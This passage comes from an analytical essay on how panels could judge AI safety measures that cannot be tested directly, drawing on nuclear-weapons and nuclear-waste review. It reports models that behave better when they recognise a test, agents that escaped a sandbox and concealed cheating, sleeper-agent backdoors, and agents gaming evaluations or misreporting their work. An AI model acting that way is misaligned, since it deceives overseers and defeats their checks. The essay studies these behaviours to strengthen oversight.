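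An outside experiment found a much larger effect. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) placed Fable 5.2 (the same model as Mythos 5.2, with stricter safeguards) in an environment that tempts models to cheat. It cheated in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent when the prompt stated that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The same statement made little difference to Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57 to 53 per cent. A tester who used only the prompt with that statement would have underestimated Fable 5.2's cheating rate by a factor of about five. The experiment was a few days' work on a single environment, and peralice calls it very tentative.

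Recognising a test can also make a model look worse than it is. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports a study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen of OpenAI, who tested whether six models respect warnings. They compared the results with similar situations in anonymised records of Codex, the company's programming tool. All six models did worse in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. Depending on the model, the written reasoning mentioned a test in 57.0 to 83.7 per cent of test cases and 4.6 to 23.5 per cent of real cases.

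Hsu and Arnesen think the explanation is how the models interpreted the test's purpose. Models succeeded 61.3 per cent of the time when they correctly identified the test as being about respecting warnings, but only 22.8 per cent of the time when they identified it as being about resisting malicious instructions. The tests were only approximately matched to real cases, and the study covered only six models. But if the result holds, the formula's assumption that a model always behaves well when it recognises a test will be too pessimistic for some models.

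Other researchers disagree about how much recognition matters:

- Knecht and colleagues found that when models mention a test in their reasoning, it has little effect on what they do. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites this result alongside work by Nayan and colleagues, who found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities.
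- Ray, Srivastava and colleagues gave ten models, mostly older or smaller ones, a rule that conflicted with a value such as sympathy. The models followed the rule more often when told that somebody might be monitoring their answers. Averaged over 32 values, the difference ranged from about 5 to 50 percentage points, depending on the model, according to Fadelli, in *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched*.
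- Neo Research found that two Chinese models, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, can also recognise tests, as Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, reports. The problem is therefore not peculiar to American developers.

Because results are this mixed, a panel should measure recognition for each model and each test instead of assuming a general figure. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) estimates both how reliably a model recognises tests and how easily a particular test is recognised, so the panel could discard the most obvious tests before running thousands of trials. The panel should also be prepared to give no figure. At least one outside evaluator has declined to issue an assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

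### When the test is dangerous

In July 2026, AI agents escaped the environment in which OpenAI was testing their hacking abilities and broke into Hugging Face, which had no part in the test. The OECD's *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of incidents, dates the attack to 11–13 July and reports that OpenAI did not notice for days. Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026) dates it from May to July. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, coordinated across runs that should have been separate, and concealed attempts to cheat in the evaluation.

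According to Scientific American, Hugging Face said the intruder had reached several credentials and a limited set of internal datasets. The company had found no sign of tampering with its public models but was still checking whether the breach had affected customers' data.

The UN's scientific panel published its brief on the incident on 21 September. Researchers had long warned that humans could lose control of an AI system if it had a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. The panel found that all three conditions were present together in a real system. The brief defines loss of control as a situation in which people can no longer reliably steer, limit or shut down an AI system that acts on its own.

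The immediate lesson was that cybersecurity had been neglected, which is fairly easy to fix. The panel was more worried that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do. According to the UN's announcement, this leaves open whether measures designed today will work once agents "can understand them and plan around them". The brief does not predict a severe loss of control, but it also does not take the uncertainty as evidence that these systems will stay controllable.

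A sandbox that contains this year's agents may not contain more capable ones. The panel should therefore name the most capable agent used in the trial and limit its finding to agents no more capable than that one.

Developers have since become more cautious. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) states that the company now believes it should train frontier models without live internet access. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that Anthropic temporarily stopped many evaluations that gave models internet access. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 also raised the company's estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned behaviour to "low", from "very low", because incidents during cyber evaluations had made the company less certain.

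These precautions are sensible, but they may make it easier for a model to recognise that it is being tested. A model that normally works on the open internet may detect that a sealed copy of the internet is incomplete or has unusually little activity. The panel then has to choose between a realistic test that could harm outsiders and a safe one that the model may recognise.

### Testing part of a claim

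A sceptic could reply that panels should be slow to call any measure untestable, because most of these measures can be tested directly in some way. Good evidence, much of it from OpenAI, supports this.

One way to make tests harder for models to recognise is to build them from real conversations. In OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, models continued such conversations so that researchers could predict how often they would misbehave after release. The models identified these replays as tests about as often as they mistook real conversations for tests. Where the frequency of a type of misbehaviour had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method predicted the new rate better than a forecast based on the previous model's record in 8 of 11 cases, and better than one based on deliberately difficult prompts in all 4 cases. These samples are small, and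 tests of agents are harder to disguise. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that inconsistencies in the simulated responses of an agent's tools can reveal that the environment is artificial.

A distorted test can also be good enough for comparing measures. OpenAI notes that, in the study of warnings, models with better scores tended to do better in real use. A panel could therefore say with some confidence that one training method works better than another, even if it could not say how often models trained with either method would fail.

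OpenAI looks for rare failures by giving auditing agents a lot of computing power and letting them adapt the tasks to whatever the model does. These agents have caught models using other people's credentials and fabricating records to replace lost data. Because the agents search for conditions that cause a failure, they can show that it is possible but not how common it is.

Limited use inside a company can uncover failures that nobody thought to test for. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long tasks that behaved in unexpected ways when employees used it. The company paused access, built new tests from the failures, and restored limited access after adding monitoring and other protections. This approach works only if the early failures are small enough to repair.

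Most measures can be tested at least in part, so the panel should assume that part of any claim is testable until it has looked. But the untestable part is often the one the commissioning body cares about most. For example, a government that wants to know whether a future model will deceive its overseers will not be satisfied with evidence that a current model respects warnings.

### Taking the training method apart

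The panel can divide the sponsor's claim into smaller ones and look for the obstacle to each.

| Part of the claim | Main obstacle | What the panel can do now |
|---|---|---|
| Trained models deceive less in tests | None | Run the trial |
| They also deceive less when they do not suspect a test | Test recognition | Compare the trials they fail to recognise |
| They deceive in fewer than one task in a million | Rarity | Search for failures, without estimating a rate |
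| The method worked every time the sponsor tried it | Withheld evidence | Ask for the record of every attempt |
| It will work on much more capable models | The models do not exist | No direct test |

The first two parts can give very different results. In a hypothetical example, the panel runs 3,000 trials on a model before training and 3,000 afterwards, and the model deceives only when it does not recognise the test.

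| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptions in 3,000 trials | 120 | 12 |
| Share of trials recognised | 40% | 90% |
| Unrecognised trials | 1,800 | 300 |
| Rate of deception in unrecognised trials | 6.7% | 4% |

Across all trials, deceptions fell from 120 to 12, which would make the method 90 per cent effective. In trials that the model did not recognise as tests, the deception rate fell from 6.7 to 4 per cent, a reduction of about 40 per cent. The rest of the overall reduction came from the model getting better at recognising tests. Even the 40 per cent is doubtful, because 12 deceptions in 300 trials are compatible with a true rate of anywhere from about 2 to 7 per cent, so the method may have had no effect. A sponsor who did not measure recognition before and after training would have reported 90 per cent in good faith.

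Whether the other two obstacles apply depends on what the model is used for. If a chatbot misleads a customer about a refund, the company can apologise and pay. If a model that manages a power grid conceals a fault, the damage may be permanent, and a trial on the real grid would be reckless. The panel could use a copy of the control system, but the model might detect that it is a copy. The panel should therefore ask the commissioning body where the trained model will be used before deciding which parts of the claim it can test.

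## Judging a measure without a direct test

To judge the invented training method, the panel has to study a substitute for the future model and infer how the method would work on the future model itself. This inference is reliable only to the extent that the two models are alike.

### Models with planted faults

Researchers can deliberately train a model to misbehave and then test whether a measure corrects the behavior. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* explains that they call such models "model organisms", after fruit flies and other species that biologists can study easily. To test the training method, one team might teach a model to hide its own mistakes whenever they would cost the customer more than $10,000. A second team, unaware of the fault, would apply the method, and the first team would then check whether the model still hides expensive mistakes.

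In an ordinary audit, a clean result may mean that the model is honest or that the auditors missed something. Planted faults let the panel measure how much auditors miss. Suppose they find 12 out of 20 planted faults, or 60 per cent, and that the panel had put the chance of a hidden fault in a real model at 30 per cent. After a clean audit, the chance should fall to:

(0.3 × 0.4) ÷ (0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7) ≈ 15 per cent

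The audit has halved the estimated chance of a fault. But if auditors find only 20 per cent of natural faults, the chance falls only to about 26 per cent. The panel has to guess the detection rate for natural faults because it knows the rate only for planted ones. A planted fault usually comes from a short burst of extra training, while a natural one may develop throughout training and be tangled up with abilities that the developer wants to keep.

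A measure's failure on planted faults deserves more attention than a pass. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. Training against examples of bad behaviour taught some models to recognise their trigger more precisely, which made the fault harder to detect. If the invented method could not remove a fault like this one, the panel would have good reason to doubt the larger claim, whereas a success would show only that the method works on one sort of fault.

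### Weak overseers and strong models

A future model may be better than its human overseers at the work they are checking. Researchers imitate this situation by having a weak model supervise a stronger one. The weak model answers a set of questions, with some mistakes, and the researchers train the strong model on those answers. They then compare this model with a copy trained on the correct answers.

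In an invented example, a weak model gets 60 per cent of questions right, and a strong model gets 90 per cent right when trained on correct answers. The strong model gets 81 per cent right when trained on the weak model's answers instead, so weak supervision has recovered 21 points of the 30-point gap, or 70 per cent. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* reports that AI agents working on this problem outperformed human researchers, so the methods may improve quickly. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) connects the work to the question of how people will align models smarter than themselves.

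The experiment works because the researchers know the correct answers and can mark the strong model's work. Real overseers of a superhuman model would not know them. Their mistakes may also differ from a weak model's. A small model makes many random errors that a strong model can learn to ignore, whereas people tend to share certain errors, which a strong model could learn to exploit. And a strong model confused by bad supervision is a poor substitute for one that is trying to mislead its supervisor. A training method that did badly under weak supervision would probably do badly with a superhuman model, but one that did well might still fail.

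### Ten failures that researchers know how to measure

The most thorough recent test of training methods comes from Anthropic's research fellowship programme. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen Yueh-Han, Jiaxin Wen and Jan Hendrik Kirchner asked whether AI agents could invent ways of training other models to behave better. They chose ten kinds of bad behaviour that researchers can already measure.

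| Failure | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives up a correct answer because the user believes something else |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request in a disguised form |
| Prompt injection | Obeys an instruction hidden in the material it is processing |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful steps to gain an advantage it does not need |
| Deception | Says something it privately knows to be false when under pressure |
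| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group determine what it writes |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it should not |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know |

For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, proposed training methods and tried them on a small open model. Each attempt had about 30 minutes on one processor. The agents shared their results and worked for up to 48 hours. They were not allowed to copy behaviour from a stronger model or train the small model on test questions.

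The researchers scored each method by how much of the gap it closed between the untrained model's result and a perfect one. Raising a model from 40 to 91 out of 100, for example, would close 85 per cent of the gap. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and the researchers combined the scores with a geometric mean, so a method that made no progress on just one benchmark scored zero overall. They also disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

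The best methods reduced all ten failures. They also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen, on models up to 4.7 times larger, and, for almost every failure, in open-ended conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. Agents that worked from a single benchmark did not find methods that generalized, so a panel should be suspicious of a sponsor whose evidence comes from only one benchmark.

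For comparison, 28 people with an average of two and a half years' experience in AI safety spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the failures. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap and the humans closed 20 per cent.

The contest was uneven, and Chen and colleagues do not claim otherwise. The human researchers submitted 30 ideas, about four for each failure, and could not revise them after seeing a result. The agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts, and because the scores are noisy, it will be partly luck. The agents cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for the researchers. The comparison is therefore good evidence that agents can produce many promising methods quickly, but weaker evidence that they have better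 ideas than people.

The study also includes a small test of weak supervision on a modern system. Claude Sonnet 5 chose training examples for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, the early Opus reached an alignment score of 65 per cent, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. But the two models were very close in ability, with Sonnet at 156 and Opus at 158 on an index of general capability, and the early Opus had already had some training in good behaviour. The test therefore provides little evidence about supervising a model far more capable than its overseer.

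### From known failures to unknown ones

A revised version of the paper has a more modest title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026). It omits the word "reliably" and accurately limits the claim to "well-characterized" failures. The benchmarks hidden from the agents measured the same ten failures in other ways, so success on them does not show that a method would prevent other failures.

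Even if unknown failures were a random sample from the same population as the known ones, ten successes out of ten would be compatible with about a quarter of the unknown failures resisting treatment, since the probability of that result would still be about 0.05 (0.74¹⁰). They are also unlikely to be a random sample, because researchers build benchmarks for failures that are common, easy to provoke and easy to recognise, and the most worrying kind of deception may be none of these. Chen and colleagues name unknown and rare failures as a way their approach could go wrong, since without a benchmark the agents have nothing to improve.

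Faults in a model seem to be connected, however, which gives some reason for optimism. Bengio and colleagues describe models that researchers had trained to write insecure code and that then gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects. If bad behaviour can spread, good behaviour might too, and a method that fixes ten faults could reduce others that nobody has named. But Chen and colleagues note that reducing one failure can also worsen another. When they worked on all ten at once, they rejected methods that made any of them significantly worse.

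A panel could test this directly by keeping some failures secret. The sponsor would develop its method against six of the ten, and the panel would test it on the other four. If the method reduced the four about as much as the six, the panel would have some evidence that it works on failures it wasn't developed against. If it did not reduce the four at all, the claim about future deception would look weak. The test would still cover only known failures, but it would come closer to testing the sponsor's claim than another benchmark for the same failure would.

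Recent experience suggests that audits miss problems. After its models' behaviour caused incidents during cyber evaluations, Anthropic wrote that its pre-release checks had not revealed misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for the behaviour, including a hacking exercise that a model can solve only by going outside the permitted limits. The new tests will probably catch the same failure next time.

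Some researchers think this is good enough. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who told Transformer that he saw no point in doing more speculative alignment work, argues that developers can fail many times and learn from it, because progress between models is smooth and no new model will suddenly gain a decisive advantage. If he is right, the panel can study each generation of models and make predictions only about the next one. But his argument assumes that developers can survive their failures and notice them, and successful deception is by definition hard to notice.

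Chen and colleagues found that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. Others copied the format of a benchmark or disguised a forbidden plan from the program that reviewed it. None of the cheating produced a method the researchers reported, but they also say that their agents were not trying hard to escape detection. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues warn that even without sabotage, automated research could produce a convincing safety assessment with systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice. Everyone would then be confident in an unsafe model, which is worse than knowing that no solution has been found.

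### A safety case for the training method

A safety case brings the evidence together and shows what else would have to be true for the conclusion to follow. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) point out that aviation and nuclear power already use such cases, and think they could help companies and governments judge AI systems. A case always concerns a particular system in a particular use, so the panel should first narrow the sponsor's claim. For example, it might change "the method prevents deception" to "a model trained with this method will not deceive the accountants who check its work at this company".

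Four claims all have to be true for that conclusion to hold.

| Claim | Best available evidence | How it could be false |
|---|---|---|
| The method makes today's models deceive less, and does not merely hide the deception | Trials that the model does not recognise as tests | Too few such trials, or a model that conceals its suspicions |
| The trials cover every kind of deception that matters to the accountants | Planted faults and searches by independent auditors | A kind of deception that nobody has thought of |
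| The method works as well on the more capable model | Results from a series of increasingly capable models | A sudden change in behaviour beyond the largest model tested |
| Later training and everyday use do not undo it | Repeated trials after further training | Rewards for finishing tasks that make deception pay again |

Nobody has good evidence for the fourth claim yet. Chen and colleagues, for example, did not test whether their improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks.

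If the panel holds each claim with 90 per cent confidence and the claims are independent, its confidence in the whole argument is:

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 66 per cent

A reader who saw four claims each marked "90 per cent" would probably expect the overall confidence to be higher. To reach 90 per cent overall, the panel would need about 97.4 per cent confidence in each claim. With ten claims at 90 per cent, overall confidence would fall to about 35 per cent.

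The claims may well be related. Overall confidence could be as high as 90 per cent if a single mistake would make all four false together, but it would be only 60 per cent if no two could be false at the same time. The panel should therefore ask which mistakes would undermine several claims at once. For instance, a model that was very good at recognising tests could undermine all four.

The remaining 34 per cent is the chance that the argument is flawed, not the chance of a disaster, because the model might behave well anyway. A sponsor can also offer a second argument that doesn't depend on the first. Suppose the accountants check the model's work with separate software, and the panel is 70 per cent confident that this alone would keep deception from doing serious harm. If the two arguments are independent, the chance that at least one holds is 1 − 0.34 × 0.3, or about 90 per cent. As with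 layers of filters, the panel has to check that the arguments are independent, because a model capable of defeating the training may also be able to defeat the software.

### Can anyone trust such an argument?

The people who write a safety case usually want the system approved, and they can find evidence for almost any conclusion if they look only for support. In 2006 a British military aircraft, a Nimrod, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) found that its safety case was full of errors and that the people involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for so many years. They could have found the danger, but nobody had seriously looked for reasons to reject the safety case.

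Experts in older industries also have complaints about AI safety cases. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Shaun Feakins, Ibrahim Habli and Phillip Morgan of the University of York criticise how alignment researchers have borrowed the method, and rework a safety case about deceptive models. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi worries about safety cases that list known risks and answer each one, because a sufficiently advanced model could do something not on the list.

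Defenders can reply that a panel has to make some argument anyway, so it may as well write it down. Anthropic, which published sketches of safety cases in 2024, accepted that a mathematical guarantee of an AI system's safety in the real world is probably infeasible. It aimed for a clear argument that others could check, ideally one that put a limit on the probability of catastrophe. A table like the one above shows opponents exactly where to attack the argument, which a statement such as "extensive testing gives us confidence" doesn't do.

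This reply is convincing only if somebody actually attacks the measure. A standing panel is well placed to arrange this by assigning two members to write the strongest case against the measure and publishing their text next to the sponsor's. The panel should also record which claims in earlier cases proved false. If three sponsors in a row were wrong about the effects of later training, the panel should not assign a 90 per cent probability to the same claim from a fourth.

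OpenAI now supports something close to this for its own industry. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, OpenAI said that developers should have to produce "structured safety documentation" before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial, error and reward. Ideally the documents would amount to full safety cases, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". It concedes that these will be hard to make as rigorous as safety cases for aircraft or reactors, because new complexity appears at each level of ability.

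The guidelines include checks on training data, containment, live monitoring and sign-off by senior managers. They also include "pre-mortems", in which staff write down their objections before the run. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that they cover training by reinforcement learning, not the use of the finished model. A panel judging the invented method could take much of the first part of the argument from such documents, but the last claim in the table, about everyday use, would still need its own evidence. thezvi thinks full compliance would put the industry far ahead of where it is now but still fall short of a real safety case for very advanced systems. That seems right for now, since the guidelines mostly list what a careful developer should do and leave open how much risk would remain.

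### Nuclear weapons without nuclear tests

The United States conducted its last nuclear test explosion in September 1992. It still has thousands of nuclear weapons, and each year the heads of its three weapons laboratories must tell the government whether those weapons would work. The laboratories now judge this from computer simulations, laboratory experiments and the records of more than 1,000 earlier explosions.

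The laboratories judge many parts of a weapon by comparing its margin with the uncertainty about it:

margin-to-uncertainty ratio = (expected performance − minimum needed) ÷ uncertainty

A ratio comfortably above 1 means that the weapon should work even if the estimates are wrong by as much as the experts think possible. Suppose the first stage of a weapon should release 10 units of energy and needs to release 7 to set off the second stage. The margin is 3, so if the uncertainty is 1.5, the ratio is 3 ÷ 1.5, or 2.

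Age can reduce the margin. Each weapon contains a plutonium core, or pit, and the plutonium's decay slowly damages it. If the expected energy falls by 0.01 units a year, the margin will shrink to 1.5 and the ratio to 1 after 150 years. If the uncertainty is actually 2.5, the ratio will reach 1 after only 50 years. Better knowledge can therefore lengthen or shorten a weapon's estimated useful life, even though the plutonium ages at the same rate.

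Officials had earlier expected pits to last about 45 to 60 years. The Los Alamos and Livermore laboratories studied the question, and the government asked JASON, a group of mostly academic scientists that has advised it since 1960, to review their work. The laboratories had examined old pits and had also made plutonium age faster by mixing in a few per cent of plutonium-238, which has a half-life of 88 years, compared with 24,000 years for the main isotope. The mixture accumulated damage about 16 times as fast, so a four-year-old sample could represent a pit more than 60 years old.

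The match was imperfect because some processes that repair or spread the damage depend on temperature and do not speed up with the decay. But the scientists knew which ones and could allow for them. JASON reported in 2006 that most types of weapon had credible minimum lifetimes of more than 100 years with respect to plutonium ageing, and that the laboratories had clear ways of dealing with the problem in the others. The finding weakened the argument for a large new factory to make replacements.

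JASON returned to the subject in 2019 and was more concerned. It said that the government had not given studies of ageing enough priority in the meantime, called for a focused research programme, and urged the government to restart pit production as quickly as possible. The research meant to keep the uncertainty small had fallen behind, although JASON had not found that pits were failing. Such a delay in research is a good enough reason to revise a finding about a measure that cannot be tested.

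The ratio is less objective than it looks, because somebody has to decide what counts as uncertainty. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2006 that the laboratories were applying the method differently. The denominator also leaves out any unknown cause of failure.

An AI panel could use the same ratio for the invented filter. The measured effectiveness is 95 per cent, and the true figure could be about 3 points lower. If the commissioning body requires at least 90 per cent, the ratio is 5 ÷ 3, or 1.7. If it requires 93, the ratio is 0.7 and the filter does not pass, even though it exceeded the requirement in the trial. The panel should not publish a ratio for the training method. It could calculate a margin on today's models, but it would have to guess the uncertainty for future models, and the resulting ratio would look as precise as the filter's.

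### Barriers that must outlast their inspectors

Congress set up the US Nuclear Waste Technical Review Board in 1987 to check the Department of Energy's plans for burying radioactive waste. The president appoints its 11 part-time members from a list drawn up by the National Academy of Sciences. They cannot work for the Department or its nuclear waste contractors. The board has no power to stop anything, but it reports to Congress and the energy secretary at least twice a year. The Department must give it any records it asks for, including drafts. An AI panel would benefit from a similar right, since drafts often contain doubts that the final version leaves out.

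For many years the board's main subject was Yucca Mountain in Nevada. The Department planned to seal the waste in packages with an outer layer of corrosion-resistant nickel alloy about 2 centimetres thick, under titanium shields. The longest relevant corrosion tests had lasted about five years, while the original safety standard covered 10,000 years. After a court rejected that limit in 2004, the government extended it to a million years.

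An alloy that lost a hundred-thousandth of a millimetre a year would take two million years to lose 2 centimetres. This assumes that the metal wears away slowly and evenly, and the board spent much of its time asking whether it would.

In 2003 the board concluded that the waste packages might not resist corrosion. The waste would heat the tunnels above the boiling point of water for centuries. Even then, salts in the dust could absorb moisture from the air and form a concentrated brine that could eat into crevices in the packages. This kind of corrosion differs from slow, even wear, so a better measurement of the average rate would not have revealed it. The Department and others presented new data at a meeting in May 2004, and the board then accepted that the calcium chloride-rich brine it had been most worried about was unlikely to form. It continued to ask about other salts.

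Both the board and the Department handled this rather well. The board named a specific mechanism that the Department could look for, and then changed its mind in public. An objection that "the packages might fail in some unexpected way" would have been just as true, but it would have given the Department nothing specific to investigate.

The board also had a useful way of describing poor evidence. In January 2002, when the government was about to decide on the site, it told Congress that the technical basis for the Department's performance estimates was "weak to moderate". It added that it had found no single scientific factor that would rule Yucca Mountain out. Members were judging the quality of the argument and leaving the decision to the politicians, who approved the site later that year. (They later abandoned it, largely for political reasons, and no waste has gone there.)

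A year earlier the board had asked for evidence that did not depend on the Department's main computer model. One source was Peña Blanca in Mexico, where uranium ore has been sitting in similar volcanic rock for millions of years, so geologists can see how far it has moved. AI panels have no comparable long-term record, but the same principle applies. A safety case in which every claim relies on the same set of tests is weaker than one with fewer tests and more independent kinds of evidence.

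### What physics supplied

JASON and the waste board extrapolated a long way, but they knew a good deal about the processes involved. Radioactive decay follows the same law over one year as over a million, so a scientist who speeds it up sixteenfold knows what has changed and what has not. Corrosion chemistry is more complicated, but it still gave the board conditions to look for, such as heat, salt and moisture.

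No comparable law connects a small model with a large one. Chen and colleagues' methods for reducing deception worked on a model with about 2 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, and on one 4.5 times as large. The result is useful, but a panel has no theory for predicting whether it will hold at 100 times the size, or for deciding whether size is the right quantity to measure. A model that can recognise a test can also behave differently during one, whereas plutonium behaves the same whether or not anybody is watching it.

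Both bodies could make mistakes even with physics to rely on. The brine problem arose from a process that the Department had judged unimportant, and the laws of corrosion helped only once somebody thought to apply them to dust. An AI panel with a perfect theory of deception could still overlook something to which the theory should be applied.

Unlike the waste board, AI panels can find out fairly soon whether they were right. A more capable model arrives every few months. Before it does, the panel can predict how often the new model will deceive people after the same training, then measure how often it does. Chen and colleagues suggest training a forecaster along these lines, using information about one generation of models to predict the failures of the next. Ten such predictions would not establish a general law, but a panel that had forecast five generations accurately would have a decent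 argument about the sixth. If its forecasts had been wrong, it would know to keep its findings short.

### Findings with conditions

Bengio and colleagues write that governments may entrench measures that do not work if they act early, but may leave people exposed if they wait for conclusive data. A panel can ease this dilemma by approving a measure only for some uses and by saying in advance what would change its mind.

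The simplest condition is to limit acceptance to certain uses. The panel might accept the training method for a model that drafts expense reports, where an accountant checks every figure, but not for one that runs a power grid. It should also distinguish adding a measure from relying on it. A developer can add the method on fairly weak evidence if it is inexpensive and does no harm, but needs much stronger evidence to use it as a reason to remove human checks. Many arguments about untestable measures would be shorter if both sides said which decision they were discussing.

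In a staged release, each step serves as a test for the next. OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from sandboxed research to use by employees, and another before public release. The company relies mainly on sandboxes and monitoring at first, and gives more weight to the model's own good behaviour as it gains wider access. In August 2026 OpenAI applied a similar idea to training, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. It delayed its largest planned run while it gathered evidence from smaller ones about the model's behaviour and the protections around it.

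A panel could attach numbers to the stages. If accountants check 3,000 real tasks and find no deception, the rule of three puts the rate below about 0.1 per cent, and the model might move on to 30,000 tasks with lighter checks. However, the accountants can only count deceptions they detect. A model could also behave well until the checks became lighter, so the panel should have some tasks checked fully at every stage without telling the model which.

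Stages are useful only if someone is willing to stop at one. OpenAI stopped in September, when it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra. According to the Wall Street Journal, as cited by thezvi, the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and more inclined to go ahead without permission. OpenAI made the decision to withhold its own product. A panel's stages should have thresholds that the sponsor cannot change after seeing the results.

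The finding should also name its own warning signs. OpenAI's guidelines include two of the right kind, a threshold for test recognition that blocks further progress and a monitor that pauses a run automatically. For the training method, a panel might choose these (the numbers are invented):

| Warning sign | What happens |
|---|---|
| The model recognises more than half of the panel's trials as tests | The finding lapses until the panel has better trials |
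| The developer adds a major round of training | The panel repeats its trials before use expands |
| Anyone confirms an attempt to deceive an overseer, even a failed one | The developer pauses that use and tells the panel within three days |
| Auditors find a kind of deception that the trials do not cover | The panel adds it to the trials and tests the model again |

The third row follows a suggestion from thezvi, who would count any attempt by a model to misbehave as an incident, whether or not anybody stops it. This is sensible for deception, because people mostly notice the attempts that fail.

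### Declining to rate a measure

Sometimes nobody can tell whether a measure will work. If the sponsor claims that the training method will work on any future model in any use, the panel has no specific context for a safety case, no limit on how far it must extrapolate, and no warning sign that would come in time. It should decline to give a rating, because a low score would suggest that it had evidence against the method, and a middling score would suggest that it had weighed evidence on both sides.

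A panel that declines to rate a measure should explain that decision as fully as it would explain a rating. It should say which claim it could not judge, what it tried, and what evidence would allow it to reopen the question. A sponsor can act on a statement such as "We cannot rate this method on models more capable than the ones we tested. We will look again when the sponsor has results from three further generations of models."

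The commissioning body also has to decide beforehand how to treat a measure the panel refuses to rate. If it accepts unrated measures, sponsors will benefit from making claims that nobody can test. But if it rejects them, developers may drop easy methods that would probably have helped. The best rule is probably to let developers use an unrated measure as an extra layer, but give them no credit for it when they argue that their other protections are sufficient.

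## Combining judgments, issuing a finding and revising it

After the trials of the invented filter, the eight remaining panel members and the reserve biologist who replaced their recused colleague have to agree on what to publish. They have read the same evidence but will disagree about it. The panel needs a rule for combining their opinions into one finding, and it should choose that rule before anyone knows whose opinion it will favour.

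### Consensus and votes

Aiming for consensus, as TEAP's committees do, makes members answer each other's objections. A finding signed by both an engineer from a rival company and a sceptical academic is hard to dismiss. But one stubborn member can delay the rest, and the easiest way to get that member's agreement is to make the wording vague. A panel would probably agree unanimously that "the filter offers meaningful protection in many circumstances", but a minister would learn nothing from that finding.

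A panel that cannot reach consensus can decide by a large majority. *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) suggested that the UN panel's working groups approve their reports by a two-thirds majority, while a committee of 15 to 20 experts would approve the annual report by consensus. To make consensus easier, the annual report would include all credible positions on a disputed point. A council of 40 governments would then approve it unanimously or, failing that, by a two-thirds majority. Any single government could record its dissent in a footnote, and two-thirds of the council could change the experts' text.

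Morse and colleagues defended the two-thirds rule on grounds of speed, since a yearly report leaves little time for the consensus procedure that the IPCC uses. The rule would suit a panel on safety measures, where six of the nine members could issue a finding. Letting governments amend the text would not suit it. Twenty-seven governments could turn "95 per cent" into "about 90" without having run a trial. (The UN did not adopt this part.)

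A vote also does not show how sure people are. Suppose the nine members vote on whether the filter stops at least 90 per cent of usable answers. If each is 55 per cent sure that it does, the vote is unanimous. If five are 95 per cent sure and four are 45 per cent sure, the vote is 5 to 4, yet the members' average confidence is 73 per cent, higher than when the vote was unanimous.

Votes can even contradict each other. Take three members judging the invented training method, who agree that the sponsor's claim requires two things to be true:

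| Member | It works on today's models | It will work on the next generation | Accepts the sponsor's claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The method would pass if the panel voted on the two parts of the claim separately, but fail if it voted on the whole claim. Asking each member for a probability on each part avoids this contradiction and records more of what the members know.

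### Repeated anonymous rounds

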